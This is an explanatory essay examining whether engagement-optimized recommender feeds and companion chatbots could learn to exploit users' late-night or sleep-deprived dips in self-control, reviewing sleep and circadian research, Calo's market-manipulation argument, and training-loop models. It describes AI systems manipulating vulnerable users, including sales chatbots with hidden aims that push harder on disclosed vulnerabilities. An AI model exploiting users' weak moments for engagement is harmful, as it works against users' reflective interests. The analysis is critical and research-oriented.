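# Whether engagement-optimizing AI learns to exploit time-of-day dips in user self-control

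## What it would mean for a system to exploit tired users

Developers often train the software behind social feeds, notification systems and chatbots to increase use. People may find it harder to stick to their plans late at night or after losing sleep. In time-targeted exploitation, a system gains extra use in the hours when a person's restraint is weak and leaves the person worse off in a way they would reject on reflection. This could happen without anyone designing it. Experiments support some parts of this idea, but others are so far only plausible.

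A person plans to put the phone down at midnight but is still watching short videos at 2 a.m. Perhaps they changed their mind because the videos were good and they had nothing to get up for. Perhaps the feed had adapted to show videos that this viewer enjoys at night and will not regret watching. Or perhaps they wanted to stop but were too tired, and the feed gained two hours of watch time from their weakened self-control.

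*Can't Stop* (2026), a study of prompts that interrupt endless scrolling, cites research on bedtime procrastination, in which people keep scrolling late at night despite intending to stop, often because their capacity for self-regulation has dropped. That research describes the person but doesn't establish what part the feed plays, since people also stay up too late with novels, which don't change according to the time.

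The platform's behavioural records cannot show why a user stayed on a video. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds, and lists six descriptions that fit. Among them, the user may enjoy such videos and want more, may have found the video eye-catching but a waste of time, or may have stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking and not watched at all. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen: an observer who sees a smoker light up cannot know whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack.

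### The basic terms

Self-control means acting on one's considered goals when a tempting alternative is at hand. Brown uses a related distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, between first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which they endorse when they think about it. For example, someone scrolling at 2 a.m. wants another video but wishes they didn't. A person's low-control window is the hours when their self-control is weaker than usual. For a nurse coming off a night shift, it might be mid-morning rather than late at night.

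The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), by an expert group on recommender systems, defines engagement as the actions that users take on recommended items, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. For a chatbot, the equivalents are replies and return visits. None of these measures shows whether people are glad of the time they spent. Regretted use is use that people later say they did not want, and identifying it generally requires asking them.

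A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and ranks the items by a score. Brown describes the usual stages. Moderation removes forbidden material, a filter cuts what may be millions of items to about 500, a ranking step scores each of those, and a last step adjusts the order, for instance so that one creator does not fill the screen. A simplified version of the score, which Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, is:

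Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is the predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on an item. The negative terms are there because, as Thorburn and colleagues write, "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

A context feature is an input that describes the situation, such as the hour or the device, rather than the user or the item. The Knight-Georgetown Institute includes day, time and location among the kinds of data used in ranking. When the hour is an input, the system can predict different dwell times for the same viewer and video at 2 p.m. and 2 a.m., and rank the video differently as a result.

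A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. California's companion chatbot law, *SB243*, describes a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The chatbot's replies can make it easier or harder for a tired person to end the conversation, even though it has no list of videos to rank.

### Adaptation and exploitation

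Time adaptation means serving different things at different hours, whether or not this harms the user. For example, a music app might play slower songs at bedtime, which would please most listeners. Time adaptation becomes time-targeted exploitation when the change in what the system serves raises engagement because the user's self-control is low, and harms the user in a way they would reject on reflection. A feed that switches to slow cooking videos after midnight meets neither condition if the viewer likes them and sleeps well enough.

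Uniform exploitation means serving content that users find tempting but later regret at every hour, without singling out the low-control window. Much of what critics object to in current products looks more like this. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, opened accounts as teenagers on 17 services and catalogued 583 instances of designs that prolong use, sorting them by whether they entice, pressure, trap or lull the user. Infinite scroll and autoplay are familiar examples of such designs, and both work without information about the time of day.

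Suppose that 30 percent of the videos in someone's feed are ones they will later regret watching. If that share stays the same all day and night, the exploitation is uniform. If it rises to 50 percent in the low-control window because such videos hold a tired viewer for longer, the additional 20 percentage points are time-targeted exploitation, on top of the uniform 30.

Uniform exploitation can still do most of its damage at night, because tired people are worse at stopping. A rested person might lose ten minutes to the same 30 percent in the afternoon, while a tired person might lose two hours to it after midnight. We should therefore expect a night-time peak in regretted use even from a feed that ignores the time of day. The difference also matters for remedies, because removing the hour from a system's inputs might reduce time-targeting but would not change uniform exploitation.

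*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies sales chatbots whose operators have given them a hidden aim, such as steering customers towards one of two options. It first compares how often the chatbot pushes exploitatively when a customer discloses a vulnerability and when the customer discloses something neutral. It then measures targeting as the amount by which that gap is larger with the hidden aim than without it. A chatbot that pushes all customers equally hard scores zero for targeting, even if it pushes very hard. The same comparison works for feeds if the low-control window replaces the disclosed vulnerability.

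### The four links

For a system to learn to exploit tired users, four things must all hold:

1. Self-control dips at predictable hours.
2. The system can observe the hour, or a proxy for it.
3. Tempting material gains more engagement in those hours than at others.
4. Training rewards that gain.

If lapses in self-control came at random, the time of day wouldn't help predict them. Even if they were regular, a system that knew only the hour would learn the average pattern and mispredict lapses for people on different schedules, such as night-shift nurses. A system with a history for each user could predict them more accurately.

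Observing the hour is probably the easiest condition for a system to meet. Even without a clock, it might use session length or a change in scrolling speed as a proxy. A companion chatbot may have more direct evidence, such as a user telling it about their insomnia. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that vulnerability shifts with circumstances, and that an AI with a long memory can use each interaction to refine its picture of where and how a user is open to influence.

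The condition about tempting material requires the late hour to raise the scores of tempting videos more than those of other videos, and for exploitation the reason has to be weaker restraint, not a change of taste. A general rise in night-time viewing is not enough, because a ranking depends on comparisons between items. If the late hour added the same amount to every video's score, the 2 a.m. feed would match the 2 p.m. one. In the formula above, an extra half unit of expected dwell time adds two points to a video's score, but those points move the video up only if competing videos gain less. Notification systems are different because the software may also choose the hour. If people respond more to everything when they are tired, that alone could shift messages towards those hours.

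Platforms that depend on advertising have a clear commercial incentive to train systems for short-term usage, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* observes that companies reward product teams for increasing it. The institute proposes that developers instead optimize for long-term user value, which means outcomes in line with people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. If a system could estimate that value well, a regretted binge at 2 a.m. would count against the videos that led to it.

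None of the four conditions requires anyone to intend harm. Brown gives an example from 2018, when Black users of Netflix reported that its recommendations seemed tailored to their race. Brown describes this as an unintended by-product of a system that used whatever patterns best predicted engagement. A feed could come to favour certain videos at certain hours in the same way, without any rule about tiredness in its code.

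Heavy night use alone proves none of the four. Some people work shifts, and some parents have no free time until eleven at night. Even a measured rise in night use can reflect users' tastes rather than weakened self-control. When a short-video platform promoted celebrity sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m., late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, although the campaign was meant to reduce it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute the rise to a demand for celebrity videos that the feed had not been fully meeting and then learned to meet.

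Evidence of regret is more relevant, but it doesn't show when self-control dips either. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered people screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose in advance, but it fits a temptation that is constant all day just as well as one that peaks at night.

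### Calo's argument about vulnerable moments

The worry that firms might target people in their weak moments goes back at least to the legal scholar Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Calo built on 1999 work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit consumers' cognitive limits. A $9.99 price tag, for example, works a little on nearly everyone. Calo argued that digital commerce would let firms tailor the practice to each person. Because consumers now deal with firms through devices and software designed by others, a firm can keep a detailed record of each consumer, control every detail of the encounter, and choose when to make contact instead of waiting for the customer to walk in. In the article's opening example, a man trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest donut shop "exactly when he was least likely to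 resist".

Calo suggested that a firm could find such moments by modelling what a rational consumer would do and then searching millions of transactions for departures from it. He conceded that the modelling is probably infeasible, since what is rational for one person may not be for another. He proposed a simpler method, in which the firm looks for departures from typical behaviour, marks the ones that profit it, and notes the circumstances. The search might show that a profitable lapse occurs only at particular times or places, such as in the morning or in an airport, and the firm would not need to know why. This part of the argument applies most closely to engagement-trained systems, which can run much the same search with no analyst looking for weaknesses.

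Sellers have always read their customers and picked their moment, but Calo argued that until recently they could not do this at scale. A salesperson could adapt to one customer and a mass advertisement could reach millions, but nothing could do both. Because firms also personalize to please people, Calo wanted the law to step in only where the interests of firm and consumer clearly diverge. That test is awkward to apply to someone scrolling at 2 a.m., because an ad-funded platform profits from the extra two hours whether the viewer enjoyed them or could not stop.

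Calo admitted that some of the article was speculative. It cited early signs, including a patent application for advertising based on behavioural economics and a trade in lists of easily fooled consumers, but no case of a firm timing its offers to an individual's lapses. Calo explained weak moments using research that treated willpower as a limited resource depleted by making decisions. After a long day, or a hundredth decision, a consumer might be "vulnerable for a short window", and a firm could count the decisions made on a phone and make an offer when the count was high. Later attempts to replicate that research have had mixed results. A count of decisions also doesn't measure the time of day or lost sleep, so the case that either makes people vulnerable has to rest on other evidence.

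## How self-control changes with the hour and with lost sleep

A feed can exploit the time of day only if people's self-control falls at predictable times. The strongest evidence is that people who miss most or all of a night's sleep become moderately worse at stopping themselves. Over an ordinary day, the average person's self-control barely seems to change. Few experiments have tested people at hours like 3 a.m., when they would normally be asleep, although those hours matter most to the worry about late-night scrolling.

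### The body clock and sleep pressure

Alertness depends largely on the circadian rhythm and sleep pressure. The circadian rhythm is the body's roughly 24-hour cycle of alertness, which continues even without daylight or mealtimes as cues. Sleep pressure is the need for sleep, which builds with time awake and falls during sleep. During the day, the circadian rhythm promotes alertness and offsets the growing sleep pressure. At night it stops doing so while sleep pressure is high, so alertness drops.

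Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, kept 13 healthy young adults awake for 39 hours. The participants followed a constant routine, staying in bed in dim light and eating an identical snack every hour, so that changes in light, meals or activity could not affect their performance. Every two hours they took a ten-minute test in which they pressed a button as soon as a stimulus appeared on a screen. Their reactions stayed fairly steady for about 16 hours, the length of a normal waking day, then slowed through the night and were slowest in the morning, just after their usual wake time. Later that day their reactions sped up again, although nobody had slept, because the circadian rhythm was again promoting alertness. They were still slower than at the same hours the day before because sleep pressure had kept building.

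Clock time is therefore only a rough guide to how tired someone is. A person who got up at 7 a.m. and is still scrolling at 2 a.m. has been awake for 19 hours, and their circadian rhythm no longer keeps them alert. If they had slept from 6 to 10 p.m., they would be at the same point in their circadian rhythm at 2 a.m. but have much less sleep pressure.

Chronotype, a person's tendency to be most alert early or late in the day, shifts the whole pattern. *The Vigilance Decrement in Executive Function* (Lara, Madrid and Correa, 2014) cites research that puts morning types two to four hours ahead of evening types in alertness, body temperature and sleep times. For a strong morning type, 10 p.m. may be like midnight to 2 a.m. for a strong evening type. Most people fall in between, 60 to 70 percent according to *The Effect of Chronotype on Risk-Taking Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022).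 If people have a daily period of low self-control, it should shift with chronotype in the same way.

A fall in alertness doesn't necessarily mean a fall in self-control, however. The 13 people in the constant routine also played a game in which they pumped up an on-screen balloon. Each pump added to their imaginary winnings, but if the balloon popped, they lost what they had earned from it. They took the most risks around midday on the first day, before they had lost any sleep, and took fewer after 29.5 hours awake. If tiredness simply made people reckless, they would have pumped more as the night went on. The experiment by Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues had few players and no real money, so it can't settle how tiredness affects risk-taking. But risk-taking and reaction times clearly followed different patterns, so a study of sleepiness can't substitute for a study of self-control.

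### How researchers measure self-control

Most of the relevant experiments measure cognitive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and stop unwanted responses. In a go/no-go task, participants press a key for nearly everything that appears on the screen but hold back for one rare item, such as the letter X. Pressing becomes a habit, and researchers count how often participants press when they shouldn't.

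A stop-signal task measures the ability to cancel an action that has already begun. The participant starts to respond to a picture, and on some trials a tone then signals them to stop. The computer delays the tone more after each success and less after each failure, until the participant stops about half the time. Researchers use that delay and the participant's usual reaction time to estimate how long the participant needs to stop.

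Researchers measure delay discounting, which is how far a person marks down a reward because it comes later, with a series of choices about money. One common questionnaire asks, for example, whether people would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. In the usual formula, a reward of A dollars that arrives after D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

dollars today. The number k is the person's discount rate, and a higher k means steeper discounting, or less patience.

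All of these tests are very different from putting down a phone. A participant in a go/no-go task wants to do well, and the wrong key press is automatic rather than tempting. Someone scrolling at 1 a.m. is enjoying it, and no experimenter expects them to stop. Delay discounting is closer, because it involves wanting something now despite being worse off later. But the questionnaire offers money in weeks or months, while the scroller is weighing another video against how they will feel at breakfast.

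### Self-control over an ordinary day

Many people feel that their willpower runs down by the evening. Psychologists once widely accepted an explanation called ego depletion, the theory that every act of self-control draws on the same limited resource. A day of holding back comments in meetings would leave less of it for resisting the phone at night. More than 200 studies appeared to support the theory, typically by finding that people who had just done something that took effort or restraint then did worse on an unrelated task.

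*A pre-registered naturalistic observation* (Randles, Harlow and Inzlicht, 2017) cites two failed attempts to replicate these results in 2016, one of them across many laboratories. The researchers in both had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Statistical reviews of the older experiments also suggested that researchers had overestimated the effect, if it exists at all. Calo's account of weak moments relied on the theory of ego depletion. Self-control might still fall in the evening for some other reason, but the theory is no longer a good reason to expect it.

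Randles and colleagues also looked for an evening dip in everyday behaviour. They used records from Cerego, a company whose software teaches and quizzes students on their course material, for two groups of psychology undergraduates over 17 weeks each. The first group completed 72,082 sessions, though the paper gives its size as both 8,867 and 5,666 students. The second group's 8,754 students completed 147,186 sessions. Students chose when to study and when to stop, and the software sent reminders based on what each student was likely to forget, regardless of the time of day.

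Students' accuracy varied by only about 1 percent between the best and worst times of day. In the second group, where the researchers could correct for time zones, accuracy was highest at around 2 p.m. Logins rose in the morning, held steady through the day and peaked late at night, falling off only at around 2 a.m. Sessions were also longer later in the day. If self-control ran down during the day, students should have studied less in the evening and been less accurate. They did tire within a session. After about 50 minutes, their accuracy was 4 to 5 percent below its peak, several times the difference between hours of the day.

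This is good evidence against a large general decline, because revising in the evening takes some self-control, but it is weaker evidence that nothing changes. Students may have studied in the evening because classes and jobs left them no other time, as the researchers acknowledge. Those who felt too tired to study at 11 p.m. did not log in, so the late accuracy scores came only from students who still felt up to it. The analysis of hours also did not compare each student's own sessions at different hours, so night owls could have supplied many of the late sessions.

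Laboratory studies avoid this problem by telling people when to turn up. In *Mechanisms of cognitive control in cadet pilots*, Gordon, Getter and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 39 Israeli Air Force cadets to take a set of tests at 7 a.m., 6 p.m. or 10 p.m. Accuracy on a go/no-go task was 95 percent at 7 a.m., 97 percent at 6 p.m. and 96 percent at 10 p.m. The groups were also about equally good at not looking towards a flashing square. On a harder task, which required rotating shapes in the mind, the 10 p.m. group took longer than the 7 a.m. group and seemed to make fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that the cadets knew they were tired and checked their answers. With only 11 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and cadet pilots may be unusually disciplined.

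There is plenty of other research on time of day, but most of it doesn't measure self-control. Munnilari, Bommasamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Diurnal variation in variables related to cognitive performance*, reviewed 11 studies that tested a total of 151 men in the morning and evening. (They left out women to avoid having to account for the menstrual cycle.) Where reaction times varied with the hour, the differences ranged from 9 to 34 percent, but the fastest time of day was not the same in every study. Men in several studies reacted fastest in the early evening, while handball goalkeepers reacted fastest in the morning. The tests covered attention, speed and accuracy but not self-control, and none of the studies met all of the reviewers' standards for research on body rhythms, such as controlling sleep, food and lighting.

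An average can also hide opposite changes, because a mixed group will look flat if morning types get worse during the day and evening types get better. Lara and colleagues tested this with 13 students who were clearly morning types and 14 who were clearly evening types. Each student came to the laboratory at 8 a.m. and at 8:30 p.m., a week apart, and spent about 20 minutes pressing a key for every digit except 3. In half of the blocks, the researchers told them to put accuracy ahead of speed.

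In those careful blocks, the morning types held back about equally well throughout the morning session but made more and more mistakes during the evening one. The evening types got steadily worse during the morning session, while in the evening they slipped at first and then levelled off. So the wrong hour mainly affected how long people could maintain their control. Across all blocks, the combination of chronotype, hour and time on the task had a partial eta squared of 0.10, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy that the other effects left over. That is a moderate effect, but the sample was small and unusual. The researchers left out everyone between the two types, and all but two of the students were women. The students had also slept about an hour and a half less before the morning session than before the evening one, so some of the evening types' trouble at 8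 a.m. may have come from short sleep.

Linkovski, Naftalovich and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Symptom-Provocation on Inhibitory Control in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They had 25 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) do a stop-signal task on their own computers three times a day for a week. Patients who tended towards being morning types stopped faster in the morning, and those who tended towards being evening types stopped faster in the evening. The match between chronotype and hour had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.22, while the hour alone did not predict stopping speed. An earlier week-long study by some of the same researchers found that OCD patients' symptoms were worse at the wrong time of day for their chronotype.

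Half of the pictures in the task set off the patient's own compulsions, such as a picture of a skin infection for someone afraid of contamination. Patients found it much harder to stop when they saw these, but the effect of the hour was not significantly larger than for pictures of flowers and houses. If the hour also matters no more for tempting videos than for other videos, a feed would have less to gain from saving them for the hours when a person's self-control is weakest. But that is a lot to infer from 25 patients with a disorder that differs from ordinary temptation.

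### Awake at 3 a.m.

We can learn little from an evening test about the middle of the night, when people would normally be asleep and the circadian rhythm has stopped keeping them alert. Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond (2025) ran the most direct experiment on this, reported in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*. They asked young adults in the United States to do the same online tasks twice, once between 3 and 5 in the afternoon and once between 3 and 5 in the morning, about a week apart and in random order. Of the 150 people they recruited for the first session, 119 finished both. Because each person took part at both times, differences between night owls and early risers could not produce a false effect.

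The participants were much sleepier at night than in the afternoon and had more lapses of attention, but they were no worse at holding back a response. In a go/no-go task with pictures of food, they wrongly pressed the key for 24.1 percent of the high-calorie foods at night and 22.2 percent in the afternoon. For low-calorie foods, the error rate was 26.8 percent at night and 28.9 percent in the afternoon. Chance could easily explain both differences. They also liked high-calorie foods no more at night than in the afternoon, and chose no more of them from a menu.

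According to the abstract, people discounted delayed rewards more steeply at night, which would mean they were less patient. But this result appeared for only one of three reward sizes, medium amounts, where the average discount rate rose from 0.018 in the afternoon to 0.023 at night. By the formula above, a person with those rates would value $50 in 30 days at about $32 in the afternoon and about $30 at night. The rate did not change significantly for small or large amounts, and over all the questions it was 0.021 in the afternoon and 0.022 at night. Kakoschke and colleagues ran eight tests of this kind on inhibition, discounting and the pull of food pictures. If the hour had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual threshold for significance would still be about one in three. The finding is a reason to repeat the experiment with real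 money, since the choices in this one were hypothetical.

The experiment also differs from late-night scrolling in ways that could hide a real effect. Participants chose which night to do the tasks. Some may have slept until an alarm woke them for the session, so they would have had less sleep pressure than someone who had been on the phone since 11 p.m. Participants knew they would be paid for finishing. The researchers also excluded extreme morning and evening types, and the extreme morning types might have struggled most.

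Some other studies do suggest that self-control dips at night. Lara and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Tom Manly and colleagues in which people withheld responses less accurately at night and in the early morning than in the afternoon and evening. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports slightly lower scores on a test of moral reasoning during night work than in the daytime, although moral reasoning is only loosely related to resisting temptation.

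### The mind after midnight

The best-known argument for a night-time dip in self-control comes from *The Mind After Midnight*, a review by Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022). They hypothesize that being awake during the body's biological night makes people more likely to act in ways that harm them, through several changes that reinforce one another. Mood is at its lowest, so people pay more attention to bad news and give it too much weight. Changes in the brain's reward system make risky choices seem more rewarding than usual. Sleep pressure and the circadian rhythm both weaken the prefrontal cortex, which plans ahead and holds back impulses, so it does less to correct the other two changes. One of their examples is a former heroin user who manages cravings during the day but finds them stronger and harder to resist at night.

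Much of the evidence that people behave differently at night is correlational. Most suicides happen during the day, when far more people are awake. After adjusting for the share of people awake, researchers found that the risk between midnight and 6 a.m. was about three times as high as at other times. At a supervised drug consumption centre, the risk of an opioid overdose was 4.7 times as high at night. Studies also link the night to violent crime, drinking, relapse into smoking and eating more processed food. These patterns concern serious harms, often among people who were already unwell or addicted, and they have other possible causes. Tubbs and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that the body may process opioids differently at night.

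The proposed mechanism has more experimental support, though some findings don't fit it. In laboratory studies, people's moods worsened when they were kept awake during their usual sleeping hours. In brain-imaging experiments, people who had lost sleep showed stronger activity in a region involved in anticipating rewards and weaker activity in one that responds to losses. But other experiments found that the brain's response to winning money was greatest in the afternoon, and that its response to pictures of food was lower in the evening, even though people reported thinking about food more. According to the review, nobody had yet studied how sleep loss and the circadian rhythm combine to affect responses to rewards.

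The hypothesis's claim that restraint weakens at night matters most here. Tubbs and colleagues cite many experiments in which sleep-deprived people did worse at planning, judging risks and holding back, but they regret that researchers ran these tests in the daytime after the lost night, rather than during it. The experiments therefore mostly show the next-day effects of sleep loss. Among studies that did test people at night, the 3 a.m. experiment found no loss of inhibition, and the players in the constant routine did not take more risks. Neither study is large or realistic enough to refute the hypothesis, but both test it more directly than most of the evidence in its favour.

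### After lost sleep

The evidence that sleep loss weakens cognitive control is better. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies with 712 healthy adults. Each study compared people who had lost some or all of their sleep with people who had slept normally. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations worse after sleep loss (Hedges' g = −0.48) on both go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person did about as well as a rested person at the 32nd percentile.

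This estimate may be somewhat too high. Seventeen of the 24 studies did not use a randomised design, so practice or differences between groups could have affected some results. Studies that find an effect are also more likely to be published. When Choong and colleagues corrected for this, the effect on stop-signal tasks shrank to −0.36, although the effect on go/no-go tasks stayed the same. The analysis also mixed short nights with whole nights awake, and in many laboratory protocols people stay up for 24 to 72 hours. Someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. and gets up for work usually loses much less sleep than that.

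Nieuwenhuys, Wadsley and colleagues (2024), in *Tired and out of control?*, tested how short sleep must be before it affects performance. On four nights at least a week apart, 24 people had 0, 2, 4 or 8 hours to sleep, and were tested at 8:15 the next morning. They watched two bars rise on a screen and lifted a finger of each hand to stop them at a target line. Sometimes one or both bars stopped early, and they had to avoid lifting the matching finger. With zero or two hours to sleep, people were slower to stop, but only when they had to hold back one hand and still move the other. With four hours, they did as well as with eight on every measure.

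A week of moderately short nights also had little effect on self-control. In a separate experiment by Kakoschke and colleagues, 118 students wore wrist sensors that tracked their sleep and tried to sleep five to six hours a night for one week and eight to nine for another. The short week made them sleepier, but on the food pictures they wrongly pressed the key for 24 percent of high-calorie foods after the short week and 28 percent after the long one. Weaker self-control after short nights would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could be chance. Their discount rates were also nearly the same, at 0.017 after the short week and 0.016 after the long one. This time, they had a one in six chance of receiving the money they chose.

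*Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 studies in which people spent two to six hours in bed for a single night. They were clearly sleepier afterwards. According to the European Sleep Research Society's summary of the work, they were also less alert on objective tests, while more complex abilities may hold up in the short term, though fewer studies have looked at those.

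The effects of severe sleep loss can outlast a short sleep. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and made more mistakes, particularly on go/no-go tasks. Three hours of sleep returned their reaction speed to normal, but their ability to hold back responses recovered only after a full night in bed. So after a night awake and a few hours' sleep, a person may feel quick again but still be more impulsive than usual.

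The evidence is less clear on whether tired people become less patient or more willing to gamble. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review that covers food, drugs and money as well as sleep, found effects in both directions. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and found that they made riskier choices in a dice game. They still learned from wins but made worse use of losses. This conflicts with the result from the balloon game, where tired players became more cautious, though the two games differ a good deal and neither experiment was large.

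Reviews of this research are also mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* found that 16 of 25 articles linked lost sleep to worse decisions of some kind. In one of those articles, several short nights made people take more risks but a single night without sleep did not, so ordinary sleep debt might matter more than the stop-signal results suggest. But *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* found that two nights of restricted sleep did not change people's tendency to gamble. It adds that journals may have favoured positive results in this young field.

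### Daily life and the people who are awake

People use their phones more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, whose participants chose to limit their own screen time, estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. That figure comes from fitting an economic model to the experiment's data, so it depends on the model's assumptions about habit and foresight. It is also an average over the whole day, so self-control problems might account for most of people's use at midnight or very little of it.

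To find out, researchers would need to ask people at various hours whether they wanted the session they had just finished, and match the answers to logs of what they did and when they slept. Such data are hard to get. Usage logs alone are much easier to collect, but they can't distinguish lapses in self-control from planned use. The Cerego students' logins also peaked late at night, and those students were presumably doing something they had planned.

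Even good data on regret would have a selection problem, because people who are awake at 3 a.m. differ from people who are asleep. Suppose 20 people out of 100 regret half of their sessions at any hour, while the other 80 regret a tenth. If everyone has one session in the afternoon, they will regret 18 percent of those sessions. If only ten of the first group and five of the second have a session at 3 a.m., they will regret about 37 percent, roughly twice the afternoon share, even though nobody's self-control has changed.

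Zhang and colleagues surveyed 547 Chinese college students and found that those who leaned more towards mornings rated their own self-control higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). People who stay up late therefore probably include more who struggle with self-control in general. Chronotype had no simple correlation with how many risks the students said they took. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether being an evening type weakens self-control, or whether people with weak self-control go to bed later and come to think of themselves as evening types.

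The reasons people are awake at night can also affect their behaviour. Tubbs and colleagues list insomnia, nightmares, stress, anxiety and the after-effects of alcohol, all of which can make it harder to manage emotions or make good decisions. They cite a study of Reddit in which posts on a forum about suicide peaked between 2 and 5 a.m., while posts on a general question forum peaked between 8 and 11 p.m. The late hour may have made some people feel worse, but people in despair also sleep badly, so they would be a larger share of those online at 4 a.m. anyway. The adjustment in the suicide statistics has the same weakness, because it corrects for how many people are awake at each hour but not for who they are.

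Guarana, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep and Self-control*, combined 61 studies and found that people who slept longer tended to have better self-control, with a correlation of 0.14. Within the same person over time, the correlation was 0.20 for sleep length and 0.35 for sleep quality. Fixed differences between people cannot explain these within-person correlations, but something else could cause both the bad sleep and the poor self-control. An argument, for example, may make someone sleep badly and also leave them short-tempered the next day. Only an experiment in which researchers set when people sleep, or when they use their phones, can rule this out.

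### Three claims about when self-control dips

The claim that people in general have less self-control in the evening has little support. Cadets did about as well at 10 p.m. as at 7 a.m., students' accuracy barely changed over the day, and the theory that once predicted an evening decline has failed its stricter tests. Some people probably do get worse in the evening. Two small studies suggest that morning types lose some self-control by then, while evening types have less in the morning. A system that treated every user's evening as a weak moment would therefore often be wrong, but one that learned each user's pattern might find times when that user has less self-control.

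A dip in self-control in the middle of the night is plausible but unproven. Alertness falls, mood tends to get worse, and several kinds of harmful behaviour are more common among people who are awake then. But the best direct comparison of 3 a.m. with 3 p.m. found no change in people's ability to hold back and only weak, inconsistent evidence of greater impatience. The experiment didn't include an endless feed, so it doesn't show whether people find it harder to stop scrolling at 3 a.m.

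The claim about lost sleep is the best supported, at least for people who have slept two hours or less. They are moderately worse at stopping themselves, although the tests involve key presses rather than real temptations. For the more common loss of two or three hours, the results are mostly null. This limits what a platform could gain by spotting tired users from their activity. An account active at 3 a.m. and again at 7 a.m. probably belongs to someone who slept less than four hours, but in the experiment by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, four hours in bed was enough to keep people's stopping speed from slowing.

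## How a system trained on engagement could learn the hour

A recommender system could adapt to tired users without any information about sleep or self-control. If some videos keep people watching longer at night than others do, the platform's viewing records will contain that pattern, and training for engagement will rank those videos higher in the night-time feed. The evidence that this can happen comes mainly from mathematical models, simulations and laboratory games rather than commercial feeds.

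### The training cycle

We can write the score that a recommender system gives each item as

score = f(user, item, context)

Here "user" stands for what the platform has recorded about the viewer, "item" for the features of the video, and "context" for context features such as the hour. The function f is a prediction rule that training fits to past behaviour. Suppose it predicts how many more videos the viewer will watch after this one. Training then repeats a cycle:

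1. Someone opens the app at 1 a.m. The system calculates a score for each candidate video and shows the ones with the highest scores.
2. The platform records which videos it showed, at what time, and how the viewer responded.
3. An update adjusts f to bring its predictions closer to the recorded responses. If prank videos at 1 a.m. led to longer sessions than f had predicted, the update raises their scores for that hour.
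4. The system ranks videos with the new f. It now shows more prank videos at 1 a.m., and the responses to those go into the next update.

The hour is both an input to the score and part of the record used for training. A simple version of f shows where it can affect the ranking:

f = a(item) + b(hour) + c(item, hour)

The term b is the same for every video, so only c can move prank videos above cooking videos at 1 a.m. A model without a term like c cannot learn time-targeting, no matter how much data it has. Many modern recommenders use neural networks, which can fit combinations like c without an engineer specifying them.

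A system that doesn't receive the hour as an input could still rank the same videos higher in the same sessions by using a proxy such as session length or scrolling speed. A proxy might even track tiredness more closely than the clock does. For example, a nurse who scrolls slowly after a night shift would show signs of tiredness at 9 a.m.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Training on engagement can do harm mainly because people sometimes watch things they aren't glad to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem and compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

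In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of use. After each item, the impulsive self acts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the person goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self eventually has enough: after each item, the probability that it wants another is q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the person watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

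expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Let v be the average value of an item that the reflective self wants, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Unwanted items are worth nothing and still cost W each, so

expected value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

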